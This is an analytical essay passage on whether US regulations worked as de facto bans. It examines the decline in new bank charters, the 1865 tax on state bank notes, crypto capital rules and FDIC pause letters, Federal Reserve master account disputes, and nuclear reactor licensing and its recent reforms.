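The seven-year probation applied only to state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. Founders could have avoided it by getting a national charter from the OCC, but almost nobody opened a national bank either. This is strong evidence that the probation was not the main obstacle. It is not conclusive, because the FDIC also had to insure national banks and may have been just as wary of them. Existing banks, which faced no probation, sharply reduced their expansion into new local markets at the same time, and new credit unions became rarer too. Rules on capital or mortgage lending could have discouraged several of these groups at once, so the comparison is evidence only about rules aimed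 at newcomers.

New bank activity varies widely between states, even though they are all under the same federal rules. S&P Global counted 22 new banks opened, conditionally approved or pending in Florida since 2016, while 18 states had seen no activity since 2008. State laws differ, but growth and demand in Florida probably explain much of the gap. Florida's new banks also show that some founders can meet the federal standard.

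Timing can show that a rule didn't cause a decline if the decline began before anyone expected the rule, but it seldom settles much when a crisis both damages the market and leads to the rule. New charters dropped significantly during the recession of 2007–09, before Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, but founders may have held back because they expected new rules. Adams and Gramlich noted that Google searches for "regulatory reform" peaked in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, in June 2009, when the government proposed its reforms, and in July 2010, when they became law.

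Applications to open new banks had almost disappeared, so regulators were not holding back a long line of applicants. National Law Review's *FDIC Rescinds De Novo Time Period Extension* reported in 2016 that applications had dwindled to near zero over the previous few years. More recently, *De Novo Bank Chartering Trends* reported nine approvals and four openings in the year to September 2024, with eight applications under review. Many applications and few approvals would have suggested that regulators were refusing applicants or withholding decisions. The shortage of people willing to apply could be the result of a poor market or of rules that made applying pointless.

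### What happened when the rules and interest rates changed

Repeal is often the best test, because if a rule was the only obstacle, the activity should return once the rule is gone. New banks did not return in large numbers after 2016. Fewer than seven opened per year on average from 2010 to 2024, or fewer than 105 in total, so even if all of them had opened after 2016, that would be only about thirteen a year.

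Low interest rates may well explain much of the fall in bank openings just after the crisis. Rates were still very low in 2016, so a bad market could have kept repeal from reviving openings. But the Federal Reserve raised its rate to 2.5 percent in 2018 and above 5 percent in 2023. Community banks' operating income rose markedly, yet only nine banks opened in 2023, by the higher count. Both the probation and the low rates were gone by then, so neither can explain why so few banks were opening.

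Nine new banks opened in 2023, close to the number Adams and Gramlich's model predicted for good market conditions if the change it estimated from 2010 persisted. Something that changed around the time of the crisis apparently kept discouraging founders after interest rates recovered. It could be regulation, since the 2016 repeal left Dodd-Frank and the general capital rules in place.

New bank openings picked up modestly in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were near zero again. PCBB's *De Novos Are on the Rise* (2021) reported nine new banks for every 100 lost in 2021, compared with two per 100 over the previous decade. It attributed the increase to investors' growing confidence and encouragement from the government.

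Regulators have since tried much harder to attract founders. In August 2026 the FDIC promised qualified applicants a conditional decision within 120 days and final approval within the following twelve months, though it did not relax its standards, according to Mondaq's *Bank Charter Update* (2026). Applications had already begun to rise. The FDIC received ten from community bank groups in the second half of 2025, according to American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?*, and the OCC received 40 in the 18 months ending in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (2026).

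Founders seem to respond when regulators are more welcoming, though interest rates were also well above zero. Openings lag applications, and none of the banks that opened in early 2026 could have used the new procedure. Forty applications in eighteen months is about 27 a year. State charters would add to that, but it is still far below the 145 banks that opened in 2006. Sanneh (2026) reported in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back* that even sharp deregulation is unlikely to restore the old numbers.

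### Technology as another explanation

Jones and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, think technology was the main cause of the recent decline. A new bank could once attract customers in towns that lacked a convenient branch. Now large banks can serve those towns through a phone app and spread the cost of the software over millions of customers.

One article compares the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 with economic growth, interest rates, taxes, regulation, population trends and national spending on information technology. Technology spending had the largest effect. The article's model predicts 16 new banks under 2023 conditions. Lighter regulation and lower opening capital together would add 13 a year, though another figure in the article puts the increase at only five or six. Either increase would be far too small to restore the old numbers.

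But the study has only 64 yearly observations, and technology spending rose over most of the period. Other things that grew steadily, including the accumulated body of banking rules, could produce much the same pattern. The study measured regulation partly by the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes rules for the entire economy, so it could easily miss the effect of banking rules. A gradual trend also does not explain why new banks almost vanished within a few years, after decades in which their numbers had recovered from every slump.

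Branch numbers over the next few years may provide a better test. Place's *In reversal, banks now open more branches than they close* reported a net gain of 120 branches over three quarters, the first sustained growth since the recession. If established banks keep adding local offices while new banks remain rare, the obstacle is probably something that burdens newcomers in particular, such as the capital needed to open or their lack of scale.

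By the three-part test, the seven-year probation was not a de facto ban. Starting a bank was legal and almost nobody did it, but the probation was not the main reason. The post-crisis rules as a whole are a stronger candidate for a de facto ban from 2010 to 2015, because they might have kept most founders out even in a good market, though nobody has shown that they would have. Since then a few banks have opened every year, so the current system looks more like a strict license, though in many states it would be hard to distinguish from a ban.

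## How have capital rules and withheld approvals closed off lawful kinds of banking?

The shortage of new banks has several possible causes that are hard to separate. The evidence is often clearer when a government acts against one kind of banking, either by making a product unprofitable or by withholding an approval a bank needs.

### The 10 percent tax on state bank notes

Before the Civil War, most American paper money was notes issued by state-chartered banks. A holder could exchange a note for coin at the bank that issued it, but elsewhere the note often traded at a discount. In 1863 Congress created national banks, whose notes were backed by federal bonds and circulated at full value. Congress hoped state banks would convert to national charters, and it taxed their notes at up to 2 percent a year. Few large banks converted. According to AIER, a free-market research institute, only 169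 state banks converted in the nine months before March 1865.

That month Congress enacted a tax of 10 percent on any state bank notes that a bank paid out after mid-1866. A bank would have had to earn more than 10 percent on a loan made in its own notes to cover the tax. Champ (2007), in *The National Banking System*, put the circulation of state notes at $143 million in 1865, $20 million in 1866 and $4 million in 1867. Much of the fall probably came before any bank owed the tax, because banks expected it. In a companion paper, Champ counted 617 conversions to national charters in 1865 and 18 in 1866.

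Some state banks could neither convert to national banks nor stay in business. In *State Banks and the National Banking Acts*, Jaremski (2013) counted 934 conversions and 263 closures between 1863 and 1870. He attributed the large number of closures to the note tax and found that the capital requirements for national banks had prevented many state banks from converting.

The Veazie Bank of Maine paid the tax under protest and sued for a refund. In 1869 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno*. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had run the Treasury during the war, wrote that courts could not strike down a tax merely for being oppressive, since legislators answered to the voters for that. He added that because Congress had the power to provide a national currency, it could protect that currency by restraining the circulation of other notes. Justice Samuel Nelson dissented.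 He calculated that the various federal taxes on state banks came to about 16 percent a year, and warned that Congress could use such taxes to annihilate the states' power to charter banks.

State banks nevertheless survived because, instead of issuing notes, they began to credit borrowers with deposits that could be transferred by check, as the Atlanta Fed's *The Civil War era* explains. A bank that lent $100 this way owed its customers $100, just as it would have with notes, but by the rates Nelson listed, the federal tax on deposits was only half a percent a year. By 1871 the deposits of commercial banks outside the national system equaled those of the national banks.

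The tax was not the only cause of this shift. Jaremski and Rousseau (2015), in *The Dawn of an 'Age of Deposits' in the United States*, found that deposits at all banks rose from 3.8 to 7.7 percent of the economy's yearly output between 1863 and 1868, and that the rise began before the 10 percent tax. New reserve requirements had made deposits safer, and a ceiling on the total issue of national bank notes also pushed national banks toward deposits.

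Under the three-part test, the tax was a de facto ban on state bank notes but only a strict rule for state banks themselves. Whether the public gained much from it is less certain. AIER reports the economist George Selgin's finding that by October 1863 most New York discounts on notes from outside the Confederacy were modest, although the usual justification for the tax is that the old notes were a confusing mess.

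### The 1,250 percent risk weight

Modern regulators can get a similar result with a capital requirement. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets minimum standards that it expects member countries to write into their own rules. Under these standards, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and must have capital equal to at least 8 percent of the total. An ordinary business loan might have a 100 percent weight, so a $100 loan needs $8 from the bank's owners. Some cryptoassets, digital tokens recorded on a shared ledger, have a weight of 1,250 percent. Since 8 percent of 1,250 percent is 100 percent, the owners have to fund the entire holding.

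The effect on profits is easy to calculate. If an asset yields y, the bank borrows at an interest rate d, and the owners supply a fraction e of the money, their return is:

return to owners = d + (y − d)/e

Suppose the asset yields 5 percent and the bank borrows at 4 percent. If the bank's owners supply 8 percent of the money, they earn 16.5 percent on it (4 + 1/0.08). If they supply all of it, they earn 5 percent. A bank whose owners want 10 percent would buy the asset only if their share were one-sixth or less, which corresponds to a risk weight of at most about 208 percent. Most banks also have to keep capital above the 8 percent minimum. At 10.5 percent, a weight of 1,250 percent would require about $131 of capital for every $100 of tokens, which is more than the bank could lose on them.

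The example ignores taxes, running costs and losses. It also assumes too simply that owners want 10 percent however the bank funds the asset. Debt magnifies losses as well as profits, so owners who use less of it take less risk and should accept a lower return. But shareholders who are content with 5 percent can buy the asset themselves, without paying for a bank's staff and taxes, so a bank would need another reason to hold it, such as serving customers who want to trade.

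The harshest weight applies only to some tokens. The Basel Committee gives milder treatment to tokenized versions of ordinary assets and to stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) that meet its conditions. Other cryptoassets are in Group 2, where some holdings get credit for hedges and the rest, called Group 2b, get the full 1,250 percent. Banks are also supposed to keep their total Group 2 holdings below 1 percent of their core capital. A bank that goes over this limit has to treat the excess as Group 2b, and if it passes 2 percent, it has to treat all its Group 2 holdings that way.

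Regulators were this strict partly because the price of an unbacked token can fall to zero, and depositors are protected even then if a bank's owners have funded the whole holding. Hemstedt (2025), in *GFMA, ISDA Join Forces to Pushback on Basel Rules for Crypto*, reports that the Committee also cited money laundering, terrorism and fraud. Capital does little to prevent these, although it can absorb some of the resulting losses. Trade groups called the treatment "overly punitive" and out of line with the actual risks, according to Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review*.

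The standard's start date was January 1, 2026, a year later than first planned, as Barling, Chaplin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bank Capital Standards for Cryptoasset Exposures Under the Basel Framework*. It binds a country's banks only once that country adopts it, and countries may choose stricter rules. American regulators had not adopted it by the start date, and by then the Committee had agreed to speed up a review of parts of it. The Basel Committee (2026) discussed the review's progress in February, and in April the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the operators of trading venues, wrote to the Committee about what should change.

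The full risk weight, where a country applies it, is probably close to a de facto ban on banks holding unbacked tokens as an investment. Banks remain freer to hold tokens for customers. The risk weight cannot explain why American banks kept out of crypto before 2026, because it did not apply to them.

### The FDIC's pause letters

For many American banks, the conduct of their supervisors is a better explanation. In April 2022 the FDIC told the banks it supervised to notify it before starting any crypto business. Over 2022 and 2023, it sent 25 letters to 24 institutions that had shown an interest in crypto. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the agency told some of them to pause or not to expand, and asked others for more information. Banks effectively needed the FDIC's permission, although on its face the 2022 instruction required only notice.

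In *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), the FDIC's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined the letters. It found that the FDIC had set no expected timeframe for answering the banks and had not explained what would end a review.

The letters became public because a consultant for Coinbase, a crypto exchange, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDIC released a fuller set in January 2025. In February it published 175 more documents, 64 about the original 24 banks and 111 about other institutions (FDIC, 2025). In the February announcement, Travis Hill, the agency's new acting chairman, said that banks had met resistance almost every time. Some supervisors repeatedly asked for more information, some left banks waiting months for a reply, and others told them to stop. Hill concluded that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped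 trying."

Hill had criticized the policy before he took over, so his summary is not neutral. The supervisors were also acting during a bad period for crypto. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed in November 2022, and customers then withdrew most of their deposits from Silvergate, a California bank that served crypto firms. Silvergate had to sell securities at a loss to pay them, and in March 2023 it announced that it would close. In January 2023 the FDIC and the other federal bank regulators had jointly warned of fraud, volatile prices, runs on stablecoins and trouble spreading from one crypto firm to others.

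These were good reasons to worry about a bank that depended on crypto firms for deposits. They were weaker reasons to stop a bank that wanted to let customers buy small amounts of bitcoin through a partner, and they did not justify leaving either bank without an answer. Supervisors could have set limits on size or told banks what evidence would satisfy them.

In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew the notification rule and told banks they could engage in permitted crypto activities without asking first. The Federal Reserve and the OCC withdrew similar rules that spring. Winston Taylor's *Challenging A Framework That Lets Discretion Override Statutory Access*, which summarizes the law firm's brief for a crypto trade group, rightly notes that a favorable policy that depends on officials' discretion can disappear as quickly as the unfavorable one did. A bank planning a business ten years ahead has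 to allow for that.

While they lasted, the letters were probably a de facto ban for the banks that asked and got no usable answer. It is harder to estimate how much crypto business banks would otherwise have done, because token prices fell steeply in 2022 and some banks would surely have dropped their plans even without a letter.

### Chartered banks without Federal Reserve accounts

A chartered bank still needs a master account to move money on its own. This is an account at one of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks that gives the bank direct access to the central bank's payment systems. Without one, it has to send its payments through another bank.

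TNB USA, short for "The Narrow Bank," had a Connecticut charter and an unusually safe plan. It would take large deposits from institutions such as money-market funds, keep all the money at the Federal Reserve instead of lending it, and pass on most of the interest. TNB applied to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for an account in 2017 and sued the next year because it still had no decision. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020, ruling that TNB had suffered no injury a court could consider because the New York Fed had not yet refused its application.

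In a 2019 notice, the Federal Reserve Board said that banks like TNB could complicate monetary policy and draw deposits away from ordinary banks in a panic. Those are reasonable concerns, since frightened investors would naturally move their money to a perfectly safe bank. But the Board was not objecting that TNB might lose its depositors' money. Its concerns would apply to any narrow bank, however well run, so TNB could not have answered them by improving its application.

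Custodia Bank, which Wyoming had chartered to serve digital-asset companies, applied to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City for a master account in October 2020. Three months later, the Kansas City bank confirmed that Custodia was eligible and said there were "no showstoppers." Custodia still had no decision in June 2022, when it sued over the delay. The Kansas City bank refused the application in January 2023, according to The Block's *Supreme Court rejects Custodia Bank's bid for Fed master account* (2026). Officials had concluded that Custodia's focus on crypto would bring undue risk into the payment system, as ABA Banking Journal's *Appeals court upholds Fed decision to deny crypto firm master account* (2025) reports.

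The legal dispute was whether an eligible bank has a right to a Federal Reserve account. A 1980 law provides that the Federal Reserve's priced services "shall be available" to nonmember banks. Custodia argued that it could not use the services without an account, so the law entitled it to one. In October 2025 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority relied on an older provision under which Reserve Banks "may receive" deposits. It reasoned that a power to choose which deposits to accept would make little sense without a power to choose the account holders, and that Congress would not have removed such a power in a passage about pricing. It also noted that a 2022 law required the Federal Reserve to publish a list of account requests, including rejected ones.

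In March 2026, the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026), and Judge Timothy Tymkovich dissented. He thought the words "shall be available" were plain, and that the 2022 list could simply record ineligible applicants. He called refusal of an account "akin to a death sentence" for a bank, and said the ruling gave the Reserve Banks a veto over the states' power to charter banks.

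The Federal Reserve replied that Custodia could still send payments through a partner bank. Tymkovich answered that no bank had to accept Custodia as a customer, that a partner could drop it at any time, and that some services, including the main system for large wire transfers, were not available through partners. He also doubted that financial stability required such wide discretion, because the Reserve Banks had issued master accounts since 1998 and, as far as he knew, had first refused one in 2015. That record is weaker evidence than he suggests, because few earlier applicants had business models as new as Custodia's.

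On November 16, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case, so the Tenth Circuit's ruling stands and a Reserve Bank in that circuit may turn away a bank that meets every legal condition. But in March 2026, the banking division of the crypto exchange Kraken became the first crypto company to get a master account. The Federal Reserve has also proposed a limited "skinny" account that would pay no interest and allow no emergency borrowing. It aims to finish that rule by the end of 2026, according to Winston Taylor, and has paused decisions on pending applications until then. Custodia has said the limited account would not be enough for it, partly because of the lost interest.

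### The freezes on industrial loan companies

Industrial loan companies are state-chartered lenders, most of them in Utah, that can take insured deposits. A retailer or manufacturer can own one without coming under the Federal Reserve's supervision, as it would if it owned an ordinary bank. Walmart applied to open one in 2005, mainly to process card payments. Community banks and unions objected, and in July 2006 the FDIC suspended decisions on all such applications for six months. It then extended the freeze for another year for applicants with commercial parents. Walmart withdrew its application in March 2007. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed another three-year freeze on commercially owned applicants.

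Those who favored the freezes argued that a parent company might use insured deposits to support its other businesses or deny credit to competitors, and that nobody supervised the whole group. Supporters of these lenders replied that existing ones had a good record and that the FDIC could examine dealings between a lender and its parent.

An announced freeze is an open, temporary prohibition, not a de facto ban. The years after the last freeze are more ambiguous. It ended in July 2013, but the FDIC approved no new industrial loan companies until March 2020, when it approved applications from the payments firm Square and the student-loan company Nelnet. Few firms applied in those years, perhaps because they assumed the FDIC would make them wait, or because they had little interest in a deposit business when interest rates were close to zero. Companies that already had charters kept operating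 throughout, so any ban applied only to newcomers.

### Where the blocked business went

When a rule blocks a kind of banking, customers usually still want the service, and someone else may provide it, which is called displacement. State banks themselves offered the substitute after 1865, while much of the business moved to nonbank lenders after the financial crisis.

*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, examines the shift in lending to shadow banks. These lenders do not take deposits, so they escape most bank regulation, including capital requirements. Their share of new American home loans rose from about 30 percent in 2007 to about 50 percent in 2015. To test whether regulation was responsible, the economists compared counties. Shadow banks gained more market share where local banks were under more pressure to raise capital,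 were more exposed to new mortgage servicing rules or faced more lawsuits over past loans.

They also built a model of the mortgage market and used it to attribute about 60 percent of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30 percent to technology, such as online applications. The comparison between counties is better evidence than these percentages, because the model's estimate of the regulatory burden is based partly on the market share banks lost. Lawsuits over old loans also differ somewhat from rules about new ones. Still, the county results are hard to explain by technology alone, since a borrower can apply online from anywhere.

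The shadow banks sold most of their loans to government-backed buyers or had a federal agency insure them, so taxpayers could still bear much of the loss if borrowers defaulted. The stricter rules made banks safer but moved part of the lending to firms with less capital and less supervision.

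## Did licensing end nuclear construction in the United States?

Licensing made reactors slower and more expensive to build just as utilities needed fewer of them, but it did not end nuclear construction in the United States by itself. Federal regulators authorized construction of 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). Only two of the reactors they have authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Utilities placed the last order of the early boom in 1978 and eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

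### Two licenses for one reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a utility needed two licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose licensing work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975. To get the first, a construction permit, the utility submitted a preliminary design and a description of the site. The agency's staff and an advisory committee of reactor experts reviewed them, and a licensing board then held a public hearing where opponents could present evidence and question witnesses. When the plant was nearly finished, the utility submitted the final design and applied for the second license, an operating license. Opponents could then ask for another hearing.

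This arrangement let utilities start building before they had finished the design, but it also meant that the construction permit did not settle the requirements for the completed plant. If regulators discovered a hazard, they could order changes to a half-built plant, and workers might have to tear out pipes and cables they had just installed. Unlike a drug company, which learns whether it has approval before it starts selling, a utility had to spend most of the cost of a plant before learning whether it could run the plant.

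In 1989 the NRC created a combined license, which covers construction and operation and settles most design questions before building begins. The older two-step route remains available, and several of the newest projects use it.

### Calvert Cliffs and Three Mile Island

The first long delay came from environmental law. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act had required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC let its hearing boards ignore most of those effects unless somebody raised them, and it accepted other agencies' findings on matters such as water pollution. Opponents of Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, took the AEC to court. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh the environmental effects itself at every stage, even if nobody objected, and that this applied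 to plants already under construction.

After the ruling, the AEC had to rewrite its procedures, and it granted hardly any licenses for about a year and a half. Utilities still ordered about forty reactors in 1973, a record, and the first reactor at Calvert Cliffs opened in 1975.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did more lasting damage to construction. In March 1979 a valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the reactor's core melted. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and wrote new rules on training, control rooms, emergency plans and record-keeping. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, so the new rules applied to dozens of unfinished plants.

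Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost 2.8 times as much as those finished before it and took 2.2 times as long. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the new rules, because slow projects were more likely to be unfinished in 1979 whatever had delayed them. The accident's effect on work at the sites is clearer. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, measured the amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour. Over the whole period they studied, the rate fell five to six times faster at nuclear plants than in American construction generally, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980.

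One of the new rules also gave local governments a way to stop a finished plant. The NRC required an emergency plan for the area within ten miles of a reactor, which local officials normally had to carry out. On Long Island in New York, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that a safe evacuation of the area around the Shoreham plant was impossible, and it refused to take part. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion and received a full operating license in 1989, but by then it had agreed to hand the plant over to the state for dismantling, and Shoreham never sold power commercially.

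### California's conditional ban

California openly banned new reactors in 1976, but set a condition for lifting the ban. The state's Energy Commission, which has to certify any large power plant, could not certify a new nuclear one until it found that the federal government had approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste." The disposal had to be permanent. The commission then had to report its finding to the legislature, and the ban continued for another 100 legislative days, during which either house could reject the finding.

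Legislators were concerned that reactors would run out of room for spent fuel. Operators kept it in pools at the plants, and engineers had designed those pools for short-term storage because they expected the industry to reprocess the fuel. Reprocessing never developed as planned, and about 8,000 metric tons had accumulated by the early 1980s. If the pools filled up, the reactors would have to shut down. But no utility could meet the condition by designing a better plant or spending more on safety, because only the federal government could approve a disposal method.

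Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act did not allow states to impose such a ban. The federal government supported the utilities, and about thirty states supported California. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It held that the federal government has complete control of nuclear safety, but that states may decide economic questions, such as whether they need a new power plant and what kind it should be. The justices accepted California's explanation that the law's purpose was economic. The state said that a reactor might have to close early without a disposal method, and it did not want its residents to pay for that risk.

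The utilities also pointed out that the NRC had decided to continue licensing reactors while engineers worked on disposal. The justices replied that this decision allowed utilities to build but did not force them to, so a utility could obey both the federal and state governments by not building. They added that Congress had wanted to promote nuclear power but not "at all costs." Tarlock (1983) noted in *California Need Not Go Nuclear* that the outcome surprised many observers, since the justices deferred to the NRC in that term's two other nuclear cases.

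Under the majority's reasoning, California could ban new reactors because nuclear waste might make them uneconomical, but not because the waste was dangerous. Two justices disagreed on the second point and thought a state could refuse new reactors for either reason.

The condition was still unmet in 2025, almost fifty years after the law passed. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national waste site in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan and the federal government stopped work on it around 2010. California's existing plants were exempt. The two reactors at Diablo Canyon, which were already under construction in 1976, opened in the mid-1980s, and the state decided in 2022 to let them run until 2030.

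It is less clear how many reactors the law prevented. In 1980 a federal trial judge found that the law had made further investment "an unreasonable risk" and that the two utilities would revive their plans if the courts struck it down. But the utilities had an interest in telling the judge so, and three years later no one in the country was ordering reactors. When the Supreme Court ruled, the New York Times ran the headline "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban," which *States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites. The law might have mattered more after 2005, when utilities in other states began applying for new reactors.

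### How much of the cost came from safety rules

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied 107 American reactors and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not help. For three of the four standard designs that utilities had built most, the first plant was the cheapest.

To find out why, they divided the cost of one standard plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. Materials were a smaller factor. IFP, a think tank, cites a 1980 estimate from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the volume of materials in a plant had generally grown by 25 to 50 percent since the early 1970s, far too little to explain the rise in cost.

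Regulation probably caused a good part of the indirect costs. The Department of Energy's 1988 explanation began with the rapid growth of safety rules and the constant redesign that followed. It also mentioned managers preoccupied with inspections and crews who started building before the engineers were ready, but it did not quantify any of these causes. In a survey at six plants, workers attributed 27 percent of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, a problem that has little to do with safety rules.

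Eash-Gates and colleagues quantified the effect of safety rules, but only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell meant to keep radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its direct construction cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to inspections and quality checks that interrupted the work, roughly another 30 percent to research and redesign, and the remaining 40 percent or so to productivity losses that no rule had directly required.

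The 30 percent is regulation's share of the cost increase for the containment building, not for the whole plant. The containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant, and 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, when the construction boom was over. Regulation's true share for this structure is probably higher than 30 percent, because the figure leaves out indirect effects, such as redesigns made partly to satisfy regulators and partly to make construction easier. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for whole plants.

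### Costs in other countries

Comparing countries, as Grabowski and colleagues did for drugs, is another way to look for the effect of American rules. If reactors became more expensive everywhere, the technology itself would be the likely cause. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built in the world. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods, including in South Korea. They concluded that reactors have no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

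In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticized the original paper for choosing favorable data and ignoring known problems with the French figures. They also objected to its use of overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. The South Korean result deserves some caution too, because independently verified cost data from South Korea, Japan and China are largely missing, as Eash-Gates and colleagues point out.

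Leaving out interest is a serious problem here, because delay is one of the main ways that licensing could raise costs. If a builder spends money at an even pace, the full cost of a plant when it opens is:

full cost = C((1+r)^T − 1)/(T ln(1+r))

C is the overnight cost, r is the yearly cost of financing after inflation, and T is the number of years that construction takes. Here is the result for a plant with an overnight cost of $4 billion:

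| Full cost, in $ billions | Built in 5 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent financing | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 percent financing | 5.1 | 7.5 |

The higher rate alone adds $0.6 billion, and the delay alone adds $0.9 billion. Together they add almost $3 billion, although the overnight cost has not changed. Utilities faced roughly this combination after 1979, when new rules slowed construction while interest rates were the highest in the country's modern history. Because the two together add more than the sum of their separate effects, nobody can neatly divide the added cost between regulators and lenders.

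Even with these problems, the comparison is fairly good evidence that something in the United States made reactors unusually expensive. Safety rules are an obvious candidate, but American utilities also differed from foreign ones in other ways. Dozens of them managed their own projects, many with little experience of building reactors, whereas France had one national utility that ordered plants in long series.

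### Demand, interest rates and gas

Reactor orders fell from about forty in 1973 to four in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. That timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that the response to the accident killed the industry.

Electricity demand is a better explanation for that fall. Before the oil crisis of 1973, American demand had grown by about 7 percent a year, and afterward it grew by only 2 or 3 percent. A utility with 10,000 megawatts of power plants would have needed another 9,700 megawatts within ten years at the old rate, but only 2,800 at 2.5 percent. A large reactor supplies about 1,000 megawatts, so a utility that had planned for ten new reactors now needed three. Many utilities canceled coal plants as well. High interest rates then raised the cost of reactors more than that of other plants, because most of a reactor's lifetime cost comes before the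 utility can sell any of its electricity.

Regulators could still have contributed to the decline before 1979, since the AEC and NRC were already tightening their standards. They may also have been decisive for some plants that utilities abandoned in the 1980s after spending billions on them. But even with no new rules after 1973, utilities would probably have canceled many of their orders.

The market was also the main obstacle the next time utilities tried to build. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC issued combined licenses for fourteen reactors at eight sites. Companies started building only four of them and finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They abandoned the other two, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The owners of the remaining ten had permission to build and operate them but never started, mostly because new drilling methods had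 made natural gas very cheap. About a dozen existing reactors also closed in recent years while the industry struggled to compete with gas, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

An unused license does not prove that regulation was harmless, because strict rules also raise the cost of building after approval. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and steel three to four times more slowly. Possible reasons include quality control and gaps in workers' skills and training. By the three-part test, though, American reactor licensing seems very strict but not a de facto ban. It helped stop construction, along with slow growth in demand, expensive credit and, later, cheap gas, but at least in the 2010s, builders had permission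 to build.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the president have tried to make licensing faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered some license fees, offered prizes for new technology and required the NRC to speed up its procedures. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide on a license renewal for an old one. He also ordered the agency to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, after accusing it of maximizing its fees "while throttling nuclear power development."

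The order also requires the NRC to limit when it can demand design changes after construction has started, according to Mondaq's *Will Trump's Executive Orders Ignite A New Era For The U.S. Nuclear Industry?* If the limit holds, it could matter more than the deadlines, because late design changes caused so much of the damage to nuclear construction in the 1980s.

The NRC had to finish rewriting its rules by November 23, 2026. By May it had completed five of 27 planned rules, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some of the others would be late. The main changes so far are these:

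- A new licensing route for all kinds of reactors, called Part 53, became final in March. It is voluntary and relies more on calculations of risk than on detailed instructions, which the NRC wrote mostly for water-cooled plants. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, points out that it also drops the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable," a standard that tells operators to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limits as is reasonable.
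- A rule that took effect in May gives standard answers to 100 of 119 environmental questions, so an applicant whose project fits the assumptions no longer has to analyze each of them. National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) notes that 17 others still need a separate study for every site.
- Contested hearings must now end within 18, 12 or six months, depending on the complexity of the case. They used to start after the staff had finished its technical review and often took years, but under the new rule they will run alongside the review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).
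- Applicants can reuse test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense have tried out.

The NRC has been issuing construction permits quickly. Its permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming was the first commercial one for an advanced reactor in decades. In September 2026 it approved a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule. In November it approved four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas, on an 18-month review schedule.

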